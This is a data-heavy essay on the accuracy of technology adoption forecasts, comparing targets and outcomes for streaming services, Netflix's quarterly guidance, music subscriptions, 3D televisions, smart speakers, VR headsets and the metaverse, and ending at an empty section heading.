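Disney+ reached 86.8 million subscribers by 2 December 2020. Eight days later, Disney (2020) raised the target to between 230 and 260 million. Part of the increase came from including Hotstar, an Indian service that the first target had left out. Disney had since combined Hotstar with Disney+ and expected it to supply 30% to 40% of subscribers. Without Hotstar, the new target was roughly 138 to 182 million, about twice the old one.

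In August 2022 Disney split the target in two (*Q3 FY22 Earnings Conference Call*, 2022). The results for September 2024 come from Disney (2024).

| Date of target | Disney+ without Hotstar | Hotstar | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2019 | 60–90 million | not included | not given |
| December 2020 | 138–182 million (implied) | 69–104 million (implied) | 230–260 million |
| August 2022 | 135–165 million | up to 80 million | up to 245 million |
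| Actual, September 2024 | 122.7 million | 35.9 million | 158.6 million |

Disney's first target was too low, and its two later targets were too high. Excluding Hotstar, the midpoint of the first range was 0.61 times the actual number and the midpoint of the second was 1.3 times, so the second target was closer. But Disney set the first target before the service had any subscribers, and set the second with a year of results and a shorter period to forecast.

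With Hotstar included, the middle of the raised target range, 245 million, was 86 million too high. A forecast of no growth in Disney+ subscribers after December 2020 would have been closer, at 72 million too low.

### The pandemic, cricket and prices

Fortune (2020) attributed some of the early growth to the pandemic, which kept people at home soon after the launch. Disney's chief financial officer gave other reasons for the higher target, including more programmes and the addition of Hotstar. Investors liked the plan, but one analyst calculated that it would leave the next year's profit 30% lower than he had expected.

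Hotstar accounted for more than half of the shortfall. Many Indians subscribed to watch the Indian Premier League, a cricket tournament, but in 2022 Disney decided not to pay for its digital rights. Screen Daily reported that Disney cut its target because it expected to lose Indian subscribers as a result. Hotstar had about 58 million subscribers in July 2022 and 36 million in September 2024.

Disney earned an average of only $0.78 a month from each Hotstar subscriber in mid-2024, compared with $7.70 from each Disney+ subscriber in the United States and Canada. All 35.9 million Hotstar subscribers together brought in about as much revenue as 3.6 million North American ones. Disney could probably have come closer to its target by buying the cricket rights, but it judged them not worth the price.

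Disney also raised its prices. In the United States, Disney+ cost $6.99 a month at launch and $7.99 from March 2021, and in August 2022 the company announced a much larger increase. Its chief executive expected no meaningful long-term effect on cancellations. In the last quarter of 2022, Disney+ fell from 164.2 million subscribers to 161.8 million, according to Fox Business' *Disney's first-quarter earnings contain some notable elements*. Hotstar lost more subscribers than that while the rest of the service grew slightly, so the price increase was probably not the main cause. Disney stopped giving long-term subscriber targets at the same time.

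### Bundles and changed definitions

Disney also set targets for two smaller American services. It expected Hulu, which offers general entertainment, to have 40–60 million subscribers by September 2024, and later narrowed the range to 50–60 million. The actual number was 52.0 million. Disney raised its target for ESPN+, a sports service, from 8–12 million to 20–30 million, and the actual number was 25.6 million.

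Disney raised its ESPN+ target largely because it had begun to sell ESPN+, Disney+ and Hulu together at a discount. A household that wanted Disney+ and Hulu might get ESPN+ for little extra money, and Disney counted that household as a subscriber to each service. In 2020 the company expected 300 to 350 million subscriptions in total. It had 236 million in September 2024, held by a smaller number of households.

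A bundle can also add subscribers who never chose the service. Hulu gained 8.6 million subscribers in the summer of 2025, reaching 64.1 million, according to TheWrap's *Disney+, Hulu Combined Profit Grows 39% to $352 Million in Q4*. StreamTV Insider attributed the increase to a deal with the cable company Charter, which began giving basic Hulu to customers of one of its television packages at no extra cost. The increase took Hulu past the top of its old target range, a year late. Disney+, without Hotstar, had 131.6 million subscribers at the time, still below the bottom of its 2022 range.

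Those were among the last counts Disney published. That August, TheWrap's *Disney+, Hulu and ESPN+ to Stop Reporting Subscribers, Average Revenue Per User* had reported that the company planned to stop giving subscriber numbers for Disney+ and Hulu from the following quarter.

### First targets and raised targets

Other media companies also raised their forecasts. AT&T, which then owned HBO, said in October 2019 that it expected 75 to 90 million subscribers worldwide to HBO and its new streaming service, HBO Max, by the end of 2025. In March 2021 it raised this to between 120 and 150 million. ViacomCBS, later renamed Paramount, said in February 2021 that it expected 65 to 75 million streaming subscribers by the end of 2024, and a year later it raised this to more than 100 million.

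The ratios in the table compare the middle of each range with the actual number.

| Service | First target | Raised target | Actual number | Ratio, first target | Ratio, raised target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disney+ without Hotstar | 60–90 million | 138–182 million | 122.7 million | 0.61 | 1.30 |
| Hulu | 40–60 million | 50–60 million | 52.0 million | 0.96 | 1.06 |
| ESPN+ | 8–12 million | 20–30 million | 25.6 million | 0.39 | 0.98 |
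| HBO Max | 75–90 million | 120–150 million | about 130 million | 0.63 | 1.04 |
| Paramount+ | 65–75 million | over 100 million | 77.5 million | 0.90 | at least 1.29 |

The first targets for all five services were too low, and four of the five raised targets were too high. The raised target was more accurate than the first for Disney+ without Hotstar, ESPN+ and HBO Max, but less accurate for Hulu and Paramount+. The geometric mean of the ratio of target to outcome is 0.66 for the first targets and about 1.13 for the raised ones. In this small sample, companies usually improved their forecasts by raising them, but they tended to raise them too far.

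The result for HBO Max is doubtful. AT&T's media business merged with Discovery in 2022, and the 2025 count includes subscribers to Discovery's streaming service. If 20 million of the 130 million came only from Discovery, the ratios would be 0.75 and 1.23, and the two targets would be about equally wrong. AT&T also counted subscribers generously. At the end of 2020 it reported 41.5 million American subscribers to HBO and HBO Max, but only about 17 million had activated HBO Max. Most of the others could have used it through their subscriptions to the HBO cable channel.

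The Paramount+ comparison is slightly unfair to the company because its targets covered all its paid streaming services. It later closed or absorbed some of the smaller ones, so the actual number covers only Paramount+.

NBCUniversal's forecast for Peacock is harder to score because the company changed what it counted. In January 2020 it expected 30 to 35 million active accounts by 2024, many of them using a free version with advertisements. It later stopped offering the free version to new customers and began reporting paying subscribers, and it had 36 million of them at the end of 2024. The target was therefore probably a little too low, and NBCUniversal reached it with customers worth more than it had planned.

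The news streaming service CNN+ lasted a month in the spring of 2022. According to press reports, CNN had hoped for 2 million subscribers after one year and 15 to 18 million after four. About 150,000 people signed up in the first three weeks, slightly faster than the first-year target required, though new services usually attract their keenest customers first. CNN's new owner, Warner Bros. Discovery, closed the service because it wanted one large streaming service rather than several small ones, a decision that would have made any forecast of CNN+'s subscriber growth wrong.

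Only companies with strong early growth had a reason to raise their targets, so the table leaves out failures like CNN+. The companies also raised them during or soon after the pandemic, when it was unclear how many new subscribers would have joined later anyway.

### Netflix's quarterly forecasts

Netflix forecast its net additions (new members minus cancellations) every quarter until the end of 2022. Netflix's *Form 8-K* (2019) describes the published number as the company's actual internal forecast and says Netflix aimed for accuracy, not conservatism. If so, the forecasts should have been too high about as often as too low.

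Fox Business' *Netflix Will Probably Miss Its Subscriber Forecast Next Week, and That's OK* lists Netflix's subscriber forecasts for ten quarters, from the beginning of 2016 to mid-2018. Netflix's later announcements cover another 18 quarters.

| Year | Forecast net additions | Actual net additions | Forecast ratio | Quarters in which the forecast was too low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 16.1 million | 19.1 million | 0.84 | 3 of 4 |
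| 2017 | 19.1 million | 23.8 million | 0.80 | 3 of 4 |
| 2018 | 25.2 million | 28.4 million | 0.89 | 3 of 4 |
| 2019 | 28.5 million | 27.9 million | 1.02 | 2 of 4 |
| 2020 | 23.0 million | 36.6 million | 0.63 | 3 of 4 |
| 2021 | 19.0 million | 18.2 million | 1.04 | 2 of 4 |
| 2022 | 6.0 million | 8.9 million | 0.67 | 3 of 4 |

Over the 28 quarters, Netflix forecast about 137 million net subscriber additions, or 84% of the roughly 163 million it gained. Its forecasts were too low in 19 quarters and too high in nine. They came within 5% of the actual change in three quarters and missed by more than 20% of the forecast in 18. On average, they were 0.9 million too low per quarter, or 0.6 million excluding the first quarter of 2020, when the pandemic began. The average error, regardless of direction, was 1.6 million.

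The forecasts leaned low, but not overwhelmingly, with 19 too low and nine too high. If each forecast had been equally likely to be too high or too low, a split at least this uneven would still have happened about 9% of the time.

Netflix's forecast errors were small compared with its total membership. Its *Q2 21 Shareholder Letter* (2021) reported 1.5 million additions against a forecast of 1.0 million. The difference was half of the forecast but only about 0.2% of Netflix's 209 million members.

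Netflix's forecasts of its quarterly subscriber additions missed by 1.7 million on average from 2017 to 2022. Simply predicting the same additions as in the same quarter a year earlier would have missed by about 2.9 million. Before the pandemic the advantage was smaller, with average misses of about 1.2 million for Netflix and 1.6 million for the simple rule. Netflix knew how many people were joining each day and which programmes it was about to release, so it should have beaten the rule comfortably.

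Netflix's biggest forecasting error before the pandemic came in the second quarter of 2019, when it forecast 5.0 million subscriber additions and got 2.7 million. It blamed its programmes and thought the record 9.6 million additions in the previous quarter might have included people who would otherwise have joined later. The shortfall was slightly worse where prices had risen. Netflix doubted that competition was responsible, because the forecast was too high in every region and the competition had changed little.

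A much larger surge followed in the first half of 2020, when Netflix gained almost 26 million members against a forecast of 14.5 million. It warned investors that many of them had probably joined sooner than they otherwise would have, and forecast only 2.5 million additions for the third quarter. It gained 2.2 million. Disney raised its target five months after that warning. Disney+ differed from Netflix in being new and still opening in more countries, but Disney could have considered that some of its early growth might also have come from people joining sooner.

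Netflix's forecasts became less reliable again when it stopped growing. In the first quarter of 2022 it expected to gain 2.5 million members but lost 200,000, partly because it left Russia, where it had about 700,000. It then expected to lose 2 million and lost 969,000, according to Youinvest. In the last quarter for which it published a forecast, it expected to add 4.5 million members and added 7.66 million, Kirakosyan reported.

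Shaw (2022) reported that Netflix was ending its public subscriber forecasts because it wanted investors to judge it on revenue and profit. Membership and revenue had not always moved together. In the last quarter of 2018, for example, Netflix beat its forecast by 1.2 million members, but its revenue was slightly lower than analysts expected and its shares fell 4.8% (Kelleher, 2019). Netflix still forecasts membership privately, and its *Q1 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) attributes slightly higher revenue than forecast partly to faster membership growth than it had expected.

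Netflix also changed its definition of a member. Entertainment Strategy Guy's *Why Most Netflix Charts Start in 2012* (2019) criticizes the company for periodically changing the definitions in its reports over about 20 years and no longer publishing the old numbers. Until the third quarter of 2018, Netflix's forecasts included people on free trials. It then switched to paying members because trials distorted the count, according to CordCutters' *Netflix subscribers and earnings* (2020). The table uses each forecast's own definition.

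### Netflix's ceiling in the United States

In the early 2010s, when Netflix had about 30 million American members, it estimated that it could eventually have 60 to 90 million. It got this range by assuming it could become two to three times as large as HBO, which cost more and which most people could buy only with a cable package.

By mid-2018 some observers thought Netflix's growth in the United States was ending. It had 56 million paying members there and added 670,000 that quarter, 44% fewer than it had forecast. VideoNuze's *Netflix is Bedeviled by Domestic Subscriber Forecasting* questioned how much growth remained and how well the company understood its home market. A year later, after a slight fall, Netflix had 60.1 million US members, and it ended 2019 with about 61 million. From those figures alone, a forecaster might reasonably have put the ceiling in the low 60 millions.

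Netflix then stopped reporting the United States separately from Canada. The two countries together had 74.2 million members at the end of 2022, according to StreamTV Insider's *Netflix adds 7.6M global subscribers in Q4*, and 89.6 million at the end of 2024. Canada had about a tenth of the members in 2019. If that share stayed the same, the United States had about 67 million members in 2022 and 81 million in 2024, the latter equal to roughly 60% of households.

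Netflix's old estimate was right, at least up to 2024. It was also easy to meet, because the top of the range was 50% higher than the bottom and Netflix gave no date. Netflix no longer publishes regional membership, so outsiders cannot tell whether membership has since passed 90 million.

Much of the later growth came from changes to the product. In July 2019 Netflix told investors that speculation that it would sell advertising was false. In November 2022 it introduced a plan with advertisements at $7 a month, less than half the price of its most popular plan. The next year it began charging American members who shared a password with another household. Many people who already watched Netflix on someone else's account then got their own, so some of the new subscribers were not new viewers.

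### Goldman Sachs's music forecasts

Music subscriptions grew faster than Goldman Sachs expected. In its 2017 *Music in the Air* report, the bank forecast that about 850 million people would pay for music streaming by 2030, up from 112 million at the end of 2016. The IFPI, the recording industry's international trade body, counted 443 million at the end of 2020 and 752 million at the end of 2024.

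The 2030 forecast cannot be checked yet, but the path to it can be compared with the IFPI's counts. The table shows two possible paths from 112 million to 850 million, one adding the same number of people each year and the other growing by the same percentage.

| End of year | Path with equal yearly additions | Path with equal percentage growth | IFPI count | Ratios for the two paths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
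| 2020 | 323 million | 200 million | 443 million | 0.73 and 0.45 |
| 2022 | 428 million | 267 million | 589 million | 0.73 and 0.45 |
| 2024 | 534 million | 357 million | 752 million | 0.71 and 0.47 |

The count rose by 85 million in 2024. At that pace it would reach 850 million in early 2026, more than four years earlier than Goldman forecast. The forecast was therefore much too low, unless Goldman expected most of the growth to come very early.

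By 2020 Goldman had raised its forecast for 2030 to more than 1.1 billion. The new figure now looks closer than the original, since adding 85 million a year would bring the total to about 1.26 billion by 2030. Unlike Disney, Goldman does not seem to have raised its forecast too far. Its task was easier because it was forecasting a total for all services, as with smartphones and social networks, and growth did not depend on one company's programmes or sports rights.

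Goldman's revenue forecast may prove more accurate than its original subscriber forecast. In 2017 it expected recorded music to bring in $41 billion in 2030. The IFPI put 2024 revenue at $29.6 billion. Revenue grew by 4.8% that year and would have to grow by about 5.6% a year to reach the forecast. The two forecasts may differ in accuracy partly because the IFPI counts everyone who uses a paid account as a subscriber. A family plan can cover six people for less than the price of two individual subscriptions, so the number of users can rise much faster than revenue.

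## Products expected to become common that did not

Mobile phones, the internet, smartphones and streaming services all became common. Judging forecasts only by products like these makes forecasters look too cautious, because even forecasts that were right on average across all new products would look too low if checked only against the successes.

Most new products stay uncommon. In 2022, Vartanova, Selling and colleagues asked American adults about 65 products launched over the previous two decades (*Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*, 2026). Only four, including smart televisions and air fryers, were in more than half of the respondents' homes, and 37 were in fewer than 10%. The respondents came from an online panel, so the exact shares may not hold for the whole country.

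Few of those 65 products had attracted forecasts of mass adoption. 3D televisions, smart speakers, virtual reality headsets and the metaverse all did. These four are well known partly because they disappointed people, so they can help explain why forecasts are sometimes too high, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### 3D television

A 3D television shows each eye a slightly different picture, usually through special glasses. Manufacturers launched 3D sets widely in 2010, and DisplaySearch, a research firm that tracked the screen industry, raised its shipment forecasts several times. In April 2010 it forecast 27 million sets for 2013 (Digital TV News, *DisplaySearch Upgrades 3D-Capable TV Shipment Forecast*, 2010), and in July it forecast 42.9 million for 2014 (Digital TV News, *3D TV Shipments Expected to Reach 3.4M in 2010*, 2010). It raised its 2014 forecast to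 over 90 million by October and to 100 million in 2011 (TV Technology, *Sales of 3DTV Sets Expected to Reach 100M Worldwide by 2014*). Another firm, iSuppli, forecast 78 million for 2015 (Advanced Television, *3D TV shipments to hit 78m Units in 2015*, 2010).

Part of the increase between July and October may have come from counting more kinds of television. The July forecast put 3D sets at 37% of the flat-panel market, which implies a market of about 116 million televisions, while the October forecast put them at 41%, which implies about 220 million.

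Between July and October 2010, DisplaySearch doubled its forecast for 3D TVs in 2014, although sales did not justify the increase. Over the same period it lowered its forecast for 2010 from 3.4 million to 3.2 million. Widescreen Review's *3D TV Not Growing As Fast As TV Makers Expected In 2010* (2010) reports that the firm blamed limited demand on high prices and a lack of programmes, and expected both problems to ease. DisplaySearch's director of television research, Paul Gray, said there was still "a huge price jump and little 3-D content to watch," according to TV Technology's *3-D TV shipments to reach 90 million* (2010).

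DisplaySearch later counted about 41 million 3D TVs shipped in 2012, more than it had first forecast for 2013. If shipments stayed at that level in 2014, the July forecast was almost exactly right and the October forecast was 2.2 times the actual number.

Shipments of 3D televisions greatly overstate how many people watched in 3D. Manufacturers built the feature into many better televisions, so people who wanted a large, sharp picture often got 3D too. 5G spread in the same way through replacement phones, but a 5G phone uses the new network automatically. A 3D viewer has to find a 3D programme and put on glasses. According to the BBC, about half of the 1.5 million British homes with a 3D set watched the opening ceremony of the 2012 Olympics in 3D, but only about 5% watched the BBC's 3D programmes that Christmas. In 2013 the BBC suspended its 3D programmes and the American sports network ESPN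 closed its 3D channel. By 2017 the last large manufacturers had stopped making 3D sets.

### Smart speakers

Trade publications credited Gartner with forecasting that 75% of American homes would have a smart speaker by 2020, but this was almost certainly a misreading. Gartner (2016) forecast that 3.3% of the world's households would have a smart speaker by 2020, and that 75% of those households would have a single speaker, 20% would have two and 5% would have three or more. *Gartner Predicts 75% of US Households will Have Smart Speakers by 2020* (2017), which took the story from the newsletter Inside Radio, gives the same three percentages but applies them to all American households. Radio World (2017) then attributed the 75% to another firm, Edison Research.

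Gartner's real forecast of 3.3% of the world's roughly 2 billion households, or about 70 million, was probably too low. EIA (2022), a release from the American government's energy statistics agency, reports that about 40 million American households, or 32%, had smart speakers in 2020. Chinese companies were selling tens of millions of speakers a year by then.

Other firms did expect most American homes to have a smart speaker. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *More than half of US homes will have a smart speaker* (2017) reports Juniper Research's forecast, and *Forrester Smart Speaker Forecast* gives a similar one from Forrester. Strategy Analytics expected ownership to pass 50% of US homes in late 2020, according to Digital TV News' *Majority of US homes to have a Smart Speaker next year* (2019). The investment firm Loup Ventures expected ownership to grow from 28% of US households in 2018 to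 75% in 2025, according to *Loup Ventures Says 75% of U.S. Households Will Have Smart Speakers* (2019).

| Forecast | US homes with a smart speaker | Actual share | Forecast ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Juniper, 2017 | 55% by 2022 | 36% | 1.5 |
| Forrester, 2017 | 51% by 2022 | 36% | 1.4 |
| Strategy Analytics, 2019 | 50% by the end of 2020 | 32% | 1.5 |
| Loup Ventures, 2019 | 75% by 2025 | 39% | 1.9 |

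The actual share for 2020 comes from the EIA. The others come from Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial 2026* (2026), which gives the percentage of people aged 12 and over who own a smart speaker. Each of these was measured just after the end of the forecast year. Edison Research's figure for early 2021 was 33%, close to the EIA's for homes, so the comparison is probably fair. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reported in August 2026 that half of American homes with internet access had a smart speaker or a smart display. Using this more generous count would lower the ratio for Loup Ventures' forecast to 1.5.

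Smart speaker ownership rose from 7% in 2017 to 18% in 2018, according to Edison Research. Because of such rapid growth, eMarketer's *Hey Alexa, Who's Using Smart Speakers?* (2018) raised its forecast to 76.5 million American users in 2020. The forecast was good, since Edison Research's percentages imply about 76 million owners in early 2020 and 94 million a year later, although owning a speaker is not quite the same as using it.

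Forecasts that the growth would continue were too high, because smart speaker ownership stayed between 33% and 36% from 2021 to 2025. The 39% in January 2026 may be the start of new growth, but Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026) found 35% a month later. A product that a third of Americans own is still a success by most standards.

### Virtual reality headsets

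Forecasts of virtual reality (VR) and augmented reality (AR) headset sales were much less accurate than forecasts of smart speaker ownership. A VR headset fills the wearer's view with a computer-generated scene, while an AR headset adds images to the real surroundings.

In its first forecast, published in April 2016 as several companies were launching VR headsets, IDC predicted 64.8 million VR and 45.6 million AR headsets in 2020 (IDC, 2016). It cut the total to 76 million around the end of 2016 (*Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Expected to Grow*) and soon afterwards forecast 99.4 million for 2021 (*Worldwide Augmented and Virtual Reality Headset Market to Hit 99.4 Million Units*, 2017). In January 2016, Goldman Sachs forecast 125 million a year by 2025.

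| Forecast | Headsets shipped | Actual number | Forecast ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDC, April 2016 | 110 million in 2020 | 5.8 million | 19 |
| IDC, late 2016 | 76 million in 2020 | 5.8 million | 13 |
| IDC, March 2017 | 99.4 million in 2021 | 11.2 million | 8.9 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2016 | 125 million in 2025 | under 14.5 million | over 8.6 |

The totals for 2020 and 2021 come from IDC's *AR/VR Headset Shipments Grew Dramatically in 2021*. The 2025 figure of 14.5 million comes from Llamas and Ubrani (2025) and includes smart glasses, many of which have a camera and speakers but no display. According to Longform.social (2026), IDC counted only about 4 million VR and mixed-reality headsets that year. By that count, Goldman Sachs's forecast was about 30 times too high.

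A forecast of no growth would have been far more accurate. Manufacturers shipped 10.1 million headsets in 2016, which was 1.7 times the number shipped in 2020 and 0.9 times the number shipped in 2021. But most of the 2016 headsets were cheap smartphone holders, and Samsung gave many away with new phones, so those shipments were weak evidence that people would pay for a headset. Jitesh Ubrani of IDC warned in 2017 that cheap headsets might disappoint first-time users and hold the technology back, but IDC still forecast tenfold growth.

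Goldman Sachs assumed that headsets would be adopted much more slowly than smartphones or tablets, but both of those products had sold in the hundreds of millions. Its delayed-adoption scenario put headset sales at $15 billion in 2025. Even at an average price of $500, the 14.5 million devices sold would have brought in only about $7 billion.

A few forecasters expected much less. Deloitte called VR a "billion dollar niche" in 2016 and expected most of the content revenue to come from games. Canalys forecast 20 million headsets for 2020, excluding those that only hold a phone, according to BusinessGhana's *Over 2 mln VR headsets to ship in 2016*. That was still more than three times the actual number.

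IDC has repeatedly forecast rapid growth in headset shipments and then moved it to a later year. In early 2022 it expected shipments of more than 50 million in 2026. IDC's *AR/VR Market Rebounds with 18.1% Growth in Latest Quarter* (2025) forecast 87% growth for 2026. A year later, *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools* lowered that forecast to 9.5% and predicted 78.6% growth for 2027. Growth of 9.5% from the 2025 count would mean shipments of 6 to 7 million headsets in 2026, about an eighth of the number IDC expected in 2022.

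VR headset ownership has done better than sales. The share of respondents with a headset at home rose from 11.2% in 2022 to 16.8% in 2025, according to Vartanova and colleagues. Ownership can rise even while sales fall because people keep the headsets they have bought, though some of those headsets may be unused.

### The metaverse

The metaverse was a popular name in 2021 and 2022 for shared virtual worlds that might succeed the internet. Gartner (2022) predicted that by 2026 a quarter of people (about 2.1 billion at the current world population) would spend at least an hour a day there for work, shopping, education, social life or entertainment.

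Gartner defined a metaverse as a shared virtual space that combines digital and physical reality, persists over time and works on any device, from tablets to headsets. It noted that people already attended virtual classes and bought digital land in separate environments, and expected these activities to eventually move into a single one. Whether the forecast was right depends almost entirely on how much of this definition something must meet to count as a metaverse.

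| What counts as the metaverse | People there an hour a day in 2026 | Forecast ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single environment for all these activities | none | cannot be calculated |
| Any virtual world viewed through a headset | under 0.7% | over 35 |
| Any shared virtual world, on any device | perhaps 5% | about 5 |
| Any online work, shopping or entertainment | probably over 50% | under 0.5 |

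The headset figure is a generous upper limit. Manufacturers have never shipped more than 11.2 million headsets in a year, so they shipped at most 56 million in the five years to 2025, and not every owner uses one daily. The figure for virtual worlds on any device is a rough guess. McKinsey's *Value creation in the metaverse* (2022) reports the investor Matthew Ball as saying that hundreds of millions of people connected to such environments every day, counting online games such as Roblox. Five percent of the world's population would be about 400 million people.

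Under the widest definition, the forecast was correct but useless, because it was already true when Gartner published it. Gartner clearly meant something new, so it is fairest to judge the forecast as far too high.

Estimates of the metaverse's value in 2030 vary with how broadly it is defined. Citi forecast about 5 billion users and a market of $8 trillion to $13 trillion if people could use it on computers, consoles and phones. It forecast 900 million to 1 billion users and $1 trillion to $2 trillion if only headset users counted, according to FX Empire's *Citi Gets Bullish Projecting a $13 Trillion Metaverse by 2030*. IDC's current forecasts imply that manufacturers will ship only about 70 million headsets from 2026 to 2030, so Citi's forecast of headset users already looks more than ten times too high.

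Citi's estimate of the metaverse economy also depended heavily on its assumptions. Citi (2022) multiplied expected world output of about $128 trillion by the digital economy's share of it, then by the metaverse's share of the digital economy. Digital shares from 15% to 30% and metaverse shares from 10% to 50% gave results from $1.9 trillion to $19.2 trillion.

McKinsey (2022) estimated the value of the metaverse at up to $5 trillion, including as much as $2.6 trillion from online shopping. People already spent about $5 trillion a year shopping online, so the estimate depends on which purchases count as part of the metaverse. McKinsey also expected people to spend up to six hours a day in the metaverse by 2030, according to Pennington (2022). Both estimates are hard to prove wrong because "up to" also covers much lower numbers.

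### What the products had in common

Three of the four products required people to buy a new device, as videotex often did. The Oculus Rift headset cost $600 in 2016, and Fortune (2016) reported that many buyers would also need a new gaming PC. Smart speakers were much cheaper, sometimes under $50, which may be why they spread further. Only narrower definitions of the metaverse required a headset.

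People already owned good substitutes for these products. An ordinary television showed the same films, and a phone could play music or answer a spoken question. Juniper forecast smart speakers in 55% of homes, even though it expected most voice assistant use to be on smartphones. TechInsights' *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* (2026) forecasts a 6% fall in shipments in 2026, partly because of competition from phones and tablets.

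Most people also had only occasional uses for 3D and VR. Ubrani and Llamas (2026) attribute a 42.3% fall in shipments of Meta's Quest headsets in 2025 partly to weaker demand from people who were not keen gamers. Smart speakers are an exception. *Nearly Half of American Households Will Own a Smart Speaker by 2019* (Morris, 2018) reports that many owners use them daily, but mainly for small tasks such as playing music and checking the weather.

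Forecasters also relied heavily on early growth for smart speakers and headsets. Relying on early growth is not a reliable sign that a forecast will be wrong, because extending recent growth in 1995 would have predicted mobile phone subscriptions better than any of the experts did. For 3D television and the metaverse, forecasters relied more on what companies planned to sell.

Shared features are easy to find after products fail, but smartphones had some of the same ones. They were expensive new devices, and their first buyers already had phones and computers. Frequency of use distinguishes smartphones from headsets better than price does, because people carry a smartphone everywhere and use it many times a day.

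## Were the forecasts too high or too low?

People who study technology forecasts disagree about whether they are usually too high or too low. Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor, checked old forecasts in the 1980s. In his book *Megamistakes* (1989), excerpted in *Quote dump for Megamistakes*, he called most forecasts of growth markets "grossly optimistic", especially those for technological products. He thought forecasters fell in love with a technology and forgot to ask whether customers would want it at the price.

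In 1996, Tim Kelly of the ITU told telecoms forecasters that they had underestimated mobile phones for a decade. A common explanation for such underestimates is that forecasters assume each year will add as many users as the last, when adoption is speeding up.

Others think the direction of the error depends on the product and on the quantity being forecast. Albright (2002) found in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* that forecasts about computers and communications were much more accurate than forecasts in other fields. Schnaars thought computers were the only industry in which very optimistic forecasts had consistently come true.

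### The cases so far

The table groups the scored forecasts by product and by when forecasters made them. "Years ahead" is the calendar year being forecast minus the calendar year in which the forecast was made. A ratio below 1 means the forecast was too low.

| Product and date of forecasts | Forecaster | Unit | Years ahead | Forecast ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mobile phones, US, early 1980s to 1994 | probably a consultancy; magazine, operator, analysts, regulator | subscribers | 4–20 | 0.008–0.49 |
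| Mobile phones, world, 1995 | equipment makers, operator, research firm, UN agency | subscribers | 5 | 0.27–0.47 |
| Mobile phones, US, 1998 | forecasting firm | subscribers | 10 | 0.68 |
| Mobile phones, US and world, early 2000s | operator, research firms | subscribers | about 4 | 0.7–1.1 |
| Mobile phones, world, 2012 | trade body | people | 5 | 0.8 |
| Videotex, US, early 1980s | companies | households | under 10 | 4–25 |
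| Home information services, US, 1982 | research institute | households | 18 | 0.96 |
| Online shopping, US, 1983 | consultancy | revenue | about 12 | over 50 |
| Internet, world, 1995–1996 | bank, defence official, publisher, futurist | people | 4–14 | 0.24–2.5 |
| Data services on phones, 2001 | bank | people | about 5 | probably over 2 |
| 3G and 5G, mid-2000s to 2018 | research firm, equipment maker, trade body | subscriptions | 5–8 | 0.4–0.7 |
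| Smartphones, 2009–2011 | research firms | shipments | 3–4 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Smartphones, US, 2013 | independent analyst | people | 2 | 1.1 |
| Smartphones, 2016 | research firm | shipments | 4 | 1.5 |
| Single smartphone systems, 2009–2011 | research firms | shipments, market share | 3–4 | 0.21–10 |
| Tablets, 2010 | research firm | shipments | 4 | 0.20 |
| Tablets, 2012–2013 | research firm | shipments | 4 | 1.1–2.4 |
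| Social networks, US, 2007–2010 | research firm | people | 4 | 0.73–0.96 |
| Twitter and Facebook, 2009–2014 | company, bank, research firm, academics | monthly users | 2–4 | 0.13–4.1 |
| Streaming services, first targets | companies | paying subscribers | 3–6 | 0.39–0.96 |
| Streaming services, raised targets | companies | paying subscribers | 2–4 | 0.98–1.3 |
| Netflix, 2016–2022 | company | net new members | one quarter | 0.84 overall |
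| 3D televisions, July and October 2010 | research firm | shipments | 4 | 1.0–2.2 |
| Smart speakers, US, 2017–2019 | research firms, investment firm | households | 1–7 | 1.4–1.9 |
| VR and AR headsets, 2016–2017 | research firms, bank | shipments | 4–9 | 3–19 |
| Metaverse, 2022 | research firm | people | 4 | about 5 |

These forecasts are not a random sample, since badly wrong forecasts and successful products are both easier to find than the rest.

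The forecasts were too low in 11 of the 26 rows and too high or almost exactly right in 10. The other five rows contain errors in both directions. This split is not evidence of a general tendency, and grouping the forecasts differently could easily change which count is larger.

The horizon doesn't predict whether a forecast will be too high or too low either. Forecasts made 16 to 20 years ahead have ratios of 0.008, 0.02 and 0.96. Among those made four years ahead, the lowest ratio for a whole product is 0.20, for tablets, and the highest is 19, for headsets. IDC made both of these four-year forecasts, so who made a forecast isn't a reliable guide to its direction.

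Forecasters with something to sell were sometimes too low. Motorola and Ericsson stood to gain from enthusiasm about mobile phones, but their 1995 forecasts were less than half the actual number. Ericsson also underestimated 5G adoption.

Whether forecasts were too high or too low seems to depend more on how far a product had already spread. Research firms' forecasts of smartphone and tablet shipments were too low at first, then too high after the firms raised them. Streaming companies' targets mostly followed the same pattern.

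Whether forecasts were too high or too low also depends on what they counted. Some mobile phone forecasts were too low because people had more than one subscription, while some shipment forecasts were too high because people replaced their devices more slowly. Forecasts for single companies were sometimes far too high and sometimes far too low.

The view that forecasts run too high for some products and too low for others therefore fits the table best, but it is partly circular. Forecasts were too low for mobile phones and too high for headsets largely because mobile phones succeeded and headsets did not. To use this pattern, a forecaster would need to know beforehand which products would succeed.

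### Testing the straight line

The world gained about 25 million mobile subscribers in 1995 and ended the year with just under 80 million. If it had kept adding 25 million a year, it would have had about 205 million at the end of 2000, or 28% of the actual number. Motorola's forecast of 200 million was close to that. The other four forecasters in 1995 expected between 246 and 350 million, so they assumed growth would speed up, but by far too little.

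A straight-line projection from early growth would have overestimated smart speaker ownership in the United States. Ownership rose from 7% in early 2017 to 18% in early 2018. Adding 11 percentage points a year gives 51% in early 2021, but the actual figure was 33%. Strategy Analytics forecast 50% for late 2020, which is close to the straight-line projection, though the firm may have used a different method.

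Forecasts that extend the current trend in a straight line are too low while adoption is speeding up and too high once it is slowing down. Because this method can explain errors in either direction, it can't support the claim that forecasts are generally too low.

### Audits of larger samples

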